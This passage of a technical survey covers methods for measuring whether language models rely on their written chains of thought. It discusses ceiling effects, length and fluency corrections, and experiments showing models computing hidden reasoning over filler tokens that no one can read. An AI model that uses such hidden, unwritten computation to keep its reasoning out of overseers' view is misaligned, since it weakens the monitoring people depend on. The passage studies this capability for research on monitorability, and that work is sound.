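Even with a clean baseline, the gain is small for any model that can already answer unaided, whether or not it uses the reasoning. If the probability of 75 rises only from 0.97 to 0.98, the model may have taken 84 from the equations and subtracted 9, or it may have ignored them. Replacing the equations with the faulty calculation that ends in 65 would help distinguish the two cases, because only a model that uses the text should become more likely to answer 65.

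The same problem affects scores that count changed answers. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and treated frequent agreement as a sign of unfaithfulness. Among the Anthropic models they tested, with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, agreement was lowest at 13 billion. They concluded that models seem to produce faithful reasoning on a task only when they are capable enough at it but not too capable.

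In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the experiment with three families of open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They found a similar pattern in one family, but traced the high agreement of its small models to a preference for particular answer letters. A model that nearly always picks A will give the same answer with and without reasoning. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, measured how often the model chose the same letter again without reasoning, and divided the agreement rate by that share.

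After the correction, agreement closely followed accuracy, with a straight-line fit explaining 74% of the variance, up from 2.5% before. More accurate models changed their answers less, so a score meant to detect unfaithful reasoning largely measured accuracy on the task. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may store the information that the reasoning steps contain in their parameters, and can use it without writing the steps out. They advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

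Part of the correlation is unavoidable. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly without reasoning and 95% with it, both answers must be correct, and therefore identical, on at least 85% of them. Such a model doesn't need its chain for most of the questions, so the measurement isn't false, but the model may still use the chain when it doesn't need it.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) replies to Bentham and colleagues, arguing that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of how they were post-trained. To separate this effect from capability, it uses tasks with exactly known answers and a control in which the preceding steps are correct. The two conclusions can be compatible, because a capable model may follow the steps it is given and still be able to answer without them.

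Results across languages also fit the ceiling explanation. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) finds that models depend more on their reasoning in languages with fewer resources. It also cites work on mathematics problems in 11 languages, where cutting or corrupting the reasoning had more effect outside English. Models can probably answer less from memory in those languages, which would leave more for the reasoning to add. Comparisons of gains between models or languages should therefore also report the baseline probabilities, or use questions for which those probabilities are similar.

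### Training a model to answer from the reasoning alone

Hiding the question lowers the ceiling, because the reader has only the reasoning to work from. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on hiding the question. A model reads the question and writes a chain of reasoning of limited length, such as 100 tokens for school mathematics problems. The same model then has to predict the answer from the chain alone. "Markovian" means that the prediction depends only on the current state, which here is the reasoning.

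The reward is

R = log p(a|z) − log p₀(a|z₀)

where p is the model in training, z is its reasoning, p₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and z₀ is the reasoning that the frozen copy wrote. The frozen copy thus acts as both writer and reader in the comparison condition. Adding and subtracting log p₀(a|z) separates the two roles:

R = [log p₀(a|z) − log p₀(a|z₀)] + [log p(a|z) − log p₀(a|z)]

The left bracket measures how much better the new text is for the old reader, and the right bracket measures how much better the new reader is with the same text. Suppose the old reader gives 75 a probability of 0.40 after the old reasoning and 0.70 after the new reasoning, and the new reader gives it 0.90 after the new reasoning. The reward is 0.81 nats, of which 0.56 comes from better reasoning and 0.25 from better reading. The reward alone doesn't show this split, so a high value doesn't prove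 that the text became more informative.

The frozen baseline doesn't affect the direction of training either. Each batch contains several chains for one question, all scored against the same frozen chain. The algorithm then subtracts the batch's average reward, which cancels the baseline.

Viteri and colleagues compared this method with an otherwise identical one that left the question visible while the model predicted the answer. Accuracy on five tasks was:

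| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy only slightly except on GSM8K and MMLU, so the chains usually contained most of what the model needed. The improvement over the untrained model is harder to interpret. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the later improvement may come from learning to answer in the required form.

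The researchers also damaged the chains by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting text from either end. In one task the model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote a 50-token chain and predicted the next 100 tokens. Damage lowered the log-probability of the correct continuation more for the model that couldn't see the original text. The average difference rose from 0.24 nats with 20% of the chain damaged to 0.98 nats with all of it damaged. On the question-answering tasks, damage lowered accuracy more for the model trained with hidden questions. The extra drop was 25.0 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

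Viteri and colleagues take this as evidence that their model's answers depend more on its chains. The comparison favours that result, though, because the other model could still see the question when its chain was damaged. Addition was the exception, with the hidden-question model losing 1.5 points less. Both models depended heavily on the digits in their chains, and each lost about half of its correct answers when 20% of the characters were replaced.

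The researchers also gave the chains of a trained Llama model to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. On GSM8K, the chains became more useful to all three as training progressed. GPT-2 is small and old, so it is unlikely to have deciphered a hidden code, and the chains probably carried their information in ordinary language. But even GPT-2 can copy an answer that the chain states outright, and the reward doesn't discourage stating it.

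### What hiding the question can't show

Hiding the question tests whether the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, but not whether the model relies on the reasoning when it can see the question, as it normally can. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and write a correct chain afterwards. A chain can also pass the test by repeating the question. For example, "7 boxes of 12 pens, 9 sold" contains no reasoning, but it gives a capable reader everything it needs to work out the answer.

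Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with a separate model, recording how uncertain it remains about the answer after reading the chain. To test completeness, they block attention from the answer tokens to the question tokens, so the model can't draw on the question directly when it answers, and check whether the answer changes. This is a looser restriction than removing the question, because the model computed its internal representation of each reasoning token with access to the question. Those representations can therefore carry information that the words themselves don't contain.

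They also found that this measure becomes unreliable when the model is nearly certain of its answer, which is related to the ceiling problem. They prefer to measure how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the representations of the question and the reasoning. When they compared two models on questions with hints, the sensitivity measure ranked them in the expected order, but blocking access to the reasoning did not.

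*CASE* tests how much a model relies on the reasoning when it can also see the question. One measure keeps the question and changes the reasoning, and another keeps the reasoning and changes the question. To illustrate the second, suppose the pen question now has 8 boxes, but the chain still calculates 7 × 12 − 9. A model that follows the chain answers 75, and one that works from the question answers 87. The model that answers 75 counts as more faithful on this measure, although its answer to the new question is wrong.

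### Giving the reasoning to other models

Having a different model read a chain of reasoning can show whether the chain contains information that other models can use, or only prompts the model that wrote it to recall something. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a judge model to predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's exact-match score by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted answers from models other than Llama. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the task, and a smaller part was specific to Llama.

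Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave chains of reasoning from three stronger models (the writers) to four weaker ones (the readers). They divided each chain into ten segments and revealed them one at a time. After each segment, the reader either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning. With the full chain, readers came within 0.17 percentage points of the writer's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and within 0.46 points on MMLU-Pro. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, the gap was 3.63 points. The reader Qwen3-0.6B solved only 15.6% of the AIME problems on its own.

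Much of this success on AIME may be copying. When readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the chain stated the correct answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before it. Partial reasoning therefore helped mainly the readers that could build on it. The 94.5% figure doesn't prove copying, because a chain usually states its answer soon after the last necessary step, and the same tenth of a chain can contain both.

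Results differed on the other benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, when readers had to answer immediately, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the chain stated the answer. The readers differed in accuracy before seeing any of the chain, so their own knowledge explains part of their success. ZebraLogic answers have many parts, and readers that had to answer immediately had seen an average of 82.8% of the correct parts when they first succeeded, compared with 37.7% for those that could continue.

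Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used even weaker readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to compare the reasoning of 12 open models. They gave the readers increasingly long parts of 84,396 chains, let them continue, and averaged their accuracy over all lengths. They compared the models only on problems that all 12 had solved, so differences in the readers' unaided ability couldn't favour one model's reasoning over another's.

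The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for usefulness to weak readers. Accuracy and usefulness correlated at −0.39, and adjusting for length barely changed this. The abstract's claim that the best-performing models rank lowest overstates the result, since Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third for usefulness.

These transfer studies handled stated answers in different ways. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* had another model, o4-mini, delete explicit statements of the answer before passing a chain on. Roytburg and colleagues recomputed their ranking using only the part of each chain before the correct answer first appeared. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original, ranging from 0.61 to 0.92, so stated answers affected the order but didn't determine it. The two weak readers'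 rankings had a correlation of 0.90 with each other, which suggests that the order doesn't depend much on which of them reads the chains.

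## Adjusting for length and fluency

The answer-likelihood gain can depend on answer length, reasoning length and the fluency of the text. These three effects need different corrections, though papers often don't distinguish them.

### The length of the answer

For an answer of n tokens, let pₜ be the probability of token t given everything before it. Four scores are in common use:

- The summed log-probability is Σ log pₜ.
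- The per-token average is (1/n) Σ log pₜ.
- The geometric mean is exp((1/n) Σ log pₜ), which puts the per-token average back on the probability scale.
- The average probability is (1/n) Σ pₜ.

*TRACE* (2026) lists measures of a model's confidence, including the probability of the whole answer (the exponential of the summed log-probability), the geometric mean and the average probability. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the geometric mean, with the model's reasoning in the context, to reduce bias towards shorter or longer answers.

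Suppose the target answer to the pen question is "The shop has 75 pens left in stock now," which has ten tokens, including the final period. Reasoning raises the probability of the token 75 from 0.20 to 0.98, while the other nine tokens each have a probability of 0.95 with or without it.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −2.07 | −0.48 | 1.59 |
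| Per-token average | −0.21 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Geometric mean | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Average probability | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The sum keeps the full 1.59 nats, but the per-token average spreads them over nine boilerplate tokens whose probabilities didn't change, so the result looks the same as if reasoning had made every word slightly more likely. The gain compares the same answer in both conditions, so there is no length difference to correct, and dividing by the token count n only changes the unit.

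The sum has a different weakness, which is that it also counts gains on boilerplate. Suppose the reasoning repeats the phrase "the shop has pens left in stock" without calculating anything, and this raises the probability of each of the nine boilerplate tokens from 0.80 to 0.95. The answer's log-probability rises by 1.55 nats, although 75 is no more likely than before. To avoid this, an experimenter can score only the tokens that state the result, or give some tokens more weight than others. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) gives more weight to answer tokens whose probability varies a lot from one chain of thought to another. In a simulation, this weighted score tracked the reasoning-dependent tokens better than the average log-probability did, especially when they made up less than 10% of the answer. But the probability of boilerplate also varies if some chains use its phrasing and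 others don't, so the weighting can't fully separate content from style.

Length also matters when an experimenter averages over a dataset. If a two-token answer gains 1.59 nats and a 200-token proof gains 10, the average gain per answer is 5.8 nats, mostly from the proof. Pooling all the tokens gives 0.06 nats per token, again mostly from the proof. Averaging within each answer first, then across answers, gives 0.42 nats per token, mostly from the short answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that dividing by length amounts to weighting the examples differently, and they report both kinds of per-token figure.

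Comparing different answers, such as the options of a multiple-choice question, requires some correction for length, because a sum of log-probabilities over more tokens is usually lower. But averaging over tokens can overcorrect. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular and plural verb forms. After the early stages of training, the two-token singular forms always had a higher average than the one-token plural forms. This is probably because the second half of a split word is easy to predict from the first. If the halves have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.95, the word's probability is 0.095 but its geometric mean is 0.31, which is higher than the score of a one-token word with a probability of 0.30.

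### Several wordings of one answer

A model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't among the options. It can then give a wrong option such as "Puddle" a higher probability than "Whirlpool bath", even though it favours the right concept.

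Their correction divides the option's probability after the question by its probability after a short text typical of the task:

score = log P(option | question) − log P(option | domain text)

For everyday-knowledge questions, the domain text is "? the answer is:". A rare wording is unlikely with or without the question, so the effect of its rarity largely cancels. The formula has the same form as the answer-likelihood gain, but it measures the effect of adding the question rather than the reasoning. Wan and colleagues cite the formula as a basis for their version of the gain.

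Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, using 16 sets of questions. Depending on the model, it scored best or tied for best on 62.5 to 86.7% of the sets. The largest GPT-3 reached 66.7% on CommonsenseQA with the correction, compared with 61.0% with raw probability and 57.4% with per-token averaging. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a natural continuation of a passage, averaging reached 77.2% and the correction only 53.5%. Holtzman and colleagues explain that the wrong continuations there are often strange in themselves, so an option's own likelihood is useful evidence, which the correction removes.

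They also tried to eliminate the competition by reversing questions about causes and effects. They asked whether "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM" makes "the bar closed" more likely, rather than which is the likelier continuation of "The bar closed because". The scored text is then the same for both options. In one example, changing 3 AM to 3:30 AM lowered the score by about 4 nats in the original direction and by almost nothing in reverse.

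If competition between wordings were the only problem, raw probability on the reversed questions should match the corrected score on the originals. It roughly did for several smaller models. For the largest GPT-3, however, raw probability scored 83.6% on the reversed questions and 85.2% on the originals, while the correction scored 89.2% on the originals. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original questions are phrased more naturally. It is still somewhat unclear how much of the correction's advantage comes from competition between wordings.

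Another remedy is to list the options in the prompt. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that this can move nearly all the probability onto the options, but that it doesn't always improve accuracy.

The gain is less affected by this problem because the same wording appears in both of its terms. It still fails when reasoning changes which wording the model prefers. Suppose the model first gives "75" and "seventy-five" a probability of 0.20 each, then gives them 0.38 and 0.02 after reasoning in numerals. The target "75" gains 0.64 nats, even though the total probability of the correct answer is still 0.40. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent wordings removes this false gain, as does requiring the same answer format with and without the reasoning.

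### The length of the reasoning

Dividing the gain by the number of reasoning tokens seems an obvious way to adjust for long reasoning. But the result measures efficiency, and can rank a less informative text higher:

| Reasoning | Tokens | Probability of 75 | Gain (nats) | Gain per token | Gain ÷ ln(tokens + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equations | 20 | 0.98 | 1.59 | 0.079 | 0.52 |
| Both equations, plus polite padding | 40 | 0.98 | 1.59 | 0.040 | 0.43 |
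| "84 − 9" | 5 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.220 | 0.61 |

The padding halves the gain per token without removing any information. The fragment "84 − 9" has the highest gain per token, although it leaves the reader much less certain of the answer.

The last column divides by the logarithm of length, which penalizes long texts less than dividing by length itself. *ERR+* (2026) uses this divisor for a score that sums the drops in entropy over the reasoning. Without a divisor, long texts accumulate points regardless of their quality, but dividing by length itself unfairly lowers scores on hard problems that need many steps. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) also divides by log length when it rates how clearly various elements of reasoning appear in a text. Longer texts contained more of these elements, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for human reasoning and 0.76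 for models, and each doubling of length added a similar amount. That pattern justifies the logarithm for those ratings, but a gain in nats may grow differently with length. In the pens example, the logarithm reduces the penalty for padding but still ranks the fragment first.

### Removing length by regression

Regression estimates the effect of length from data instead of assuming it. The experimenter fits a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of length, and keeps the residual, the part of each score that the line doesn't predict. Suppose the line for a set of chains is

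expected gain = 0.2 + 0.4 ln(tokens)

The two equations are 20 tokens long and have an expected gain of 1.40 nats and a residual of 0.19. The padded version has an expected gain of 1.68 nats and a residual of −0.09. The residual measures how a chain's gain compares with the usual gain for its length, not how much the chain contributes.

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, show how much this adjustment can change a result. They tested whether a model behaves as if it were reasoning when the prompt doesn't ask it to. They gave the model each question with three prompts: one asked for step-by-step reasoning, one asked for a direct answer, and one was neutral. They then measured six features of its behaviour, including the entropy of its predictions, the time per token and the consistency of its answers when they reworded the question.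 Their score is the neutral condition's distance from the direct condition minus its distance from the reasoning condition, so a positive score means that neutral behaviour looks more like reasoning. This score has the same problem with length as an answer-likelihood gain does.

For the adjusted score, Singh and colleagues regressed every feature on the logarithm of the response's length and computed the distances from the residuals. They tested two versions of Qwen3-4B, Thinking and Instruct, with 50 questions per task. The tasks included two controls that need no multi-step reasoning: single-step arithmetic, such as 8 × 6, and factual questions, such as the number of US states. They ran everything on two software systems, with these results on one of them:

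| Task | Thinking, raw | Thinking, adjusted | Instruct, raw | Instruct, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.37 | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 2.57 | 0.72 | 2.17 | 0.29 |
| Single-step arithmetic (control) | 1.17 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Factual questions (control) | 1.90 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

The raw score was significantly positive in five of the eight combinations of control task, model and system, and the adjusted score in only one. That one result, for the Instruct model on arithmetic, had a p-value of 0.046, didn't recur on the other system and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. On GSM8K, the adjusted score stayed clearly positive for both models on both systems. Without the adjustment, the Thinking model would have appeared to reason more about the number of US states than the Instruct model did about mathematics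 problems.

The adjustment probably removed a real artefact, but the evidence is limited. Singh and colleagues caution that a non-significant score isn't proof of a zero score, and in the exceptional case the adjustment raised the score from 0.14 to 0.58. The lengths also barely overlapped. On StrategyQA, nearly all direct answers had 5 or 6 tokens, while about 95% of neutral responses had more than 110. A line fitted across such a gap mostly reflects the difference between the prompts, which the score should measure. Singh and colleagues also split the GSM8K questions into thirds by the length of the written reasoning and found positive scores in every third. This split makes the questions more comparable, but within each third direct answers are still much shorter than neutral responses.

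### When length is part of the effect

Regression treats length as a confounder, something that affects the score without being part of the effect of interest. Length can also be a mediator, a step between cause and effect. Singh and colleagues give the example of hidden reasoning that makes a response longer, in which case adjusting for length removes some of the signal along with the artefact. This makes their StrategyQA result for the Instruct model hard to interpret. Adjustment lowered the score from 2.17 to 0.29, and the regression can't show whether the lost 1.88 came from wordiness or from reasoning. They also consider the dataset a weak test because its yes/no format leaves little room for changes in accuracy.

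The same objection applies to the gain. A problem with seven boxes and one subtraction takes two equations, but a problem with five kinds of stationery takes more, and each extra equation may be useful. Wan and colleagues found that models wrote shorter reasoning on questions where they already had a strong belief. Those questions also leave less room for a gain, so a regression across questions would attribute some of the baseline's effect to length.

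Comparing several chains for the same question keeps difficulty constant. But a longer chain may contain an extra useful step, so adjusting for length can still remove real content. Singh and colleagues conclude that separating the two explanations requires changing length directly. Asking the model for longer reasoning isn't enough because, as *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* points out, this also changes what the model writes.

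### Bounded ratios

Some researchers rescale the gain so that it lies between −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues do this in their tests of reasoning health. With p₁ for the answer's probability with reasoning and p₀ for its probability without, the ratio is

(log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

The ratio is 0 when reasoning makes no difference and approaches 1 as p₀ approaches 0 while p₁ stays fixed. Dividing both log-probabilities by the answer's length leaves the ratio unchanged, but length bias remains because boilerplate still affects it. The ratio is 0.98 for the bare answer 75 and 0.62 for the ten-token sentence, although the gain is 1.59 nats in both cases.

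Near certainty, the ratio is also high for tiny gains:

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.33 |

The ratio depends only on the factor by which −log p shrinks. That factor is 6.6 when the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and 10.5 when it rises from 0.90 to 0.99, so the second change scores higher although its gain in log p is a sixth as large. When p is close to 1, −log p almost equals the probability of giving some other answer. The ratio is therefore a reasonable measure of the share of the remaining error that the reasoning removed, but not of how much the reasoning contributed.

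This behaviour can make the ratio misleading on easy questions. When the baseline is high, the plain gain is small, which at least shows that there was little to measure, but the ratio can turn a negligible difference, or numerical noise, into a score near 1. An average of ratios should therefore be reported with the baseline probabilities and the gains in nats.

### Fluency

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. For reasoning z of T tokens, it is

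perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(zₜ | q, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁))

Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty, and 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5. Low perplexity means the text resembles what the model would write itself.

Fluency can affect the gain without any change in information. Suppose someone rewrites the pen calculation as "7 x12 iz 84 ;; 84 tkae away 9 iz 75". This keeps every number and operation, but the reader has rarely seen such text before an answer, so the probability of 75 might drop from 0.98 to 0.70. The gain would then fall from 1.59 to 1.25 nats, which means 0.34 nats of apparent content depended on form. When an experiment damages reasoning to test whether the model relies on it, the effect of unfamiliar text can likewise be mistaken for the effect of lost information.

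Perplexity is also a rough guide to information because text can be hard to predict and still carry little of it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) found that phrases in which a model talks to itself have persistently low token probabilities but carry little information relevant to the reasoning. Deleting them makes a text more predictable and removes almost no relevant information.

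Perplexity also depends on length, even though it is an average. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, collected 16,000 solutions to 800 mathematics problems from four models and scored them with Qwen3-4B-Base. Choosing the solutions with the highest average log-probability favoured those with longer steps. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the reasoning could branch there, and it affects the average less when the step is long. In one of their examples, an 8-token step beginning "But again" had an average log-probability of −2.15, while a 67-token step with the same opening had an average of −0.41.

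Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. One leaves the first token of each step out of the average. The other uses regression to estimate the effect of the share of first tokens (the number of steps divided by the number of tokens) and subtracts it. Models trained on solutions chosen with these corrections were on average about 6% and 9% more accurate than those trained with the best earlier method of this kind. This supports using the corrections to choose training data, but doesn't show that the corrected score measures fluency alone.

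*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) instead uses only a text's least likely tokens, because many likely ones are generic. The choice made little difference in that paper, since rankings based on the ordinary average correlated at 0.983 with those based on the least likely tokens.

### Fluency-matched controls

Rather than adjust the score afterwards, an experimenter can compare the reasoning z with another text z′ that has similar length and perplexity but lacks the relevant content:

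gain over control = log p(a|q,z) − log p(a|q,z′)

Liu and colleagues' version replaces the chain with the same number of tokens of well-formed reasoning about a different kind of puzzle. If the original chain makes the answer much more likely than the replacement does, neither length nor well-formed prose can easily explain the difference.

Such a text may still be fluent only in isolation. A calculation of dates is ordinary prose, but it is unexpected after a question about pens, so its perplexity given the question may be high. The experimenter should therefore match the texts on perplexity measured given the question. Even then, two texts can have the same perplexity while one has a few very surprising tokens and the other has many mildly surprising ones.

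The control can also mislead the reader. If the date calculation ends in 31, the reader may copy 31 and lower the probability of 75 from 0.20 to 0.06. The gain over the control is then 2.79 nats, of which 1.20 come from the control lowering that probability. Carlon and colleagues swapped reasoning between questions, and their results suggest that this happens in practice.

A text about the same shop that reaches no result avoids both problems, because it matches the topic and style without offering a rival answer. An example is "The shop keeps its pens in boxes and sells some of them every day". But this text contains no equations, so the comparison still mixes the effect of the correct numbers with the effect of seeing any calculation. A calculation with wrong numbers would match the format more closely, but it would again lead the reader to a rival answer.

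## Filler text: separating content from extra computation

A row of dots gives the model extra tokens to compute over but, unlike a calculation from another problem, doesn't suggest a competing answer. Comparing the reasoning with the same amount of filler therefore helps estimate how much of the gain in answer likelihood could come from extra computation alone.

### Why meaningless tokens can help

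Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, from the layer below's activation at that position. An operation called attention also brings in activations from earlier positions. Each extra token adds a position where the model can calculate something about the question, even if the token is only a dot.

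Written reasoning adds positions, but it also returns results to the model's first layer. When the model writes "84", that token becomes input, and the model can use every layer to subtract 9. The experimenter chooses filler dots in advance, so they carry no results back. A result from layer 40 at one dot can reach only the higher layers at later positions. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it answers, however many dots there are.

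Filler should help most when a problem splits into parts that the model can compute in parallel. If the shop also sold pencils and rulers, the model could compute the stock of each at different dots and add the results in a later layer. Filler should help much less with a long calculation where each step depends on the previous result.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes this limit formally. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. If the number of filler tokens grows polynomially with the input length, the circuit becomes larger but not deeper, so the model stays within TC⁰. With a long enough chain of thought, the model can solve problems beyond TC⁰, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Filler can still help with searches within TC⁰.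 For example, the model could check every combination of k items from a list of n by examining one combination at each of nᵏ filler tokens.

A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps it can take without writing anything readable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way for AI companies to measure it and share the result.

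### The token-matched control

To run the control, the experimenter counts the tokens in the reasoning z and replaces them with the same number of filler tokens, f. The question, the prompt format and the target answer stay the same. The gain then splits into two parts:

gain = [log p(a|q,z) − log p(a|q,f)] + [log p(a|q,f) − log r(a|q)]

The left bracket is the gain over filler, and the right bracket is the gain from filler. Suppose twenty dots raise the probability of 75 from 0.20 to 0.30, and the twenty tokens of equations raise it from 0.20 to 0.98. The total gain from the equations is then 1.59 nats, of which 1.18 is the gain over filler and 0.41 is the gain from filler. If the filler never varies, any expected gain from it is part of the KL divergence described earlier.

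The reliability of this split depends on the filler. If the dots disrupt the model's prediction and lower the probability of 75 to 0.05, the gain over filler is 2.98 nats, nearly twice the total gain. The experimenter should therefore report all three probabilities.

Matching the token count takes care, because "one two three" and "1 2 3" can split into different numbers of tokens, and the split varies between models. The filler must also come after the question, since computation at earlier positions can't use the question.

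### From no benefit to a measurable one

In early tests, the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. Pfau and colleagues cite these results from 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues and by Kshitij Sachan. The tests used common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, which may not contain the kind of problem that filler helps with.

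Pfau and colleagues therefore designed problems that should benefit from filler text. In one, called 3SUM, the model sees a list of short digit strings and must say whether any three add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A model can solve this in parallel by using each dot to add one pair of strings and then checking in a later layer whether a third string completes the sum.

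The researchers trained a very small transformer, with 34 million parameters, from scratch. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. The version without dots reached 66%, which was close to guessing, despite five times as many training steps. On a second task, matching pairs of disguised inputs, accuracy was 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a written chain of thought.

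The 3SUM model learned to use the dots only after special training. Half of its training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written chains that listed the sums of pairs, which showed the model a method it could carry out in parallel. A model trained on dots alone reached about 71% accuracy on slightly longer lists, no better than without filler. Written chains in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't teach the model to use dots either. Ordinary reasoning usually has this form, so it wasn't obvious that ordinary training would teach a model to compute over filler.

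Larger models have since shown a benefit without special training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported this in 2025 for several models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) says he found that counting to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked steps of recall. One of the harder test questions in a Redwood Research blog post is to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

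### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) compared 13 models on arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations and on multiplication of four-digit numbers. A third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, was too easy for most of the models. Each task had 1,000 problems, the same in every condition.

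The researchers used 17 kinds of filler, including counting, digits of pi, animal names, dots, the word "pause" and random tokens. Each was a fixed sequence, so it couldn't carry information about a particular question. The prompt contained ten solved examples with the same filler between question and answer. Where the provider allowed it, they also wrote the start of the model's reply, up to "Answer:", so the model couldn't write out any reasoning first.

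The table shows accuracy without filler and the change, in percentage points, when the filler was counting from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens). An asterisk marks models whose replies the researchers couldn't start for them.

| Model | Arithmetic | Change | Multiplication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
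| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
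| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

With 1,000 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so changes of two or three points could easily be chance. The larger gains are less likely to be chance, and the largest that Baherwani and colleagues report in any of their tests is 13 points. They still describe the benefit as small compared with that of written reasoning on the same problems. GPT-5.5 already scored close to 100% on both tasks, so measuring the effect in models at least as capable will require harder problems.

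The 30-point rise for Opus 4.6 is probably mostly an artefact of selection. The model wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies to the arithmetic problems with filler, and the researchers discarded those replies, leaving roughly 100 problems that were probably the easy ones. Results from Opus 4.5 show how large this effect can be. When the model produced the counting itself, it also wrote out reasoning in 61% of its replies, and its accuracy on the rest was 67.4%. When the researchers started the answer for it, nearly all the visible reasoning disappeared and accuracy fell to between 57% and 58%. The selection effect was almost as large as the benefit of the filler.

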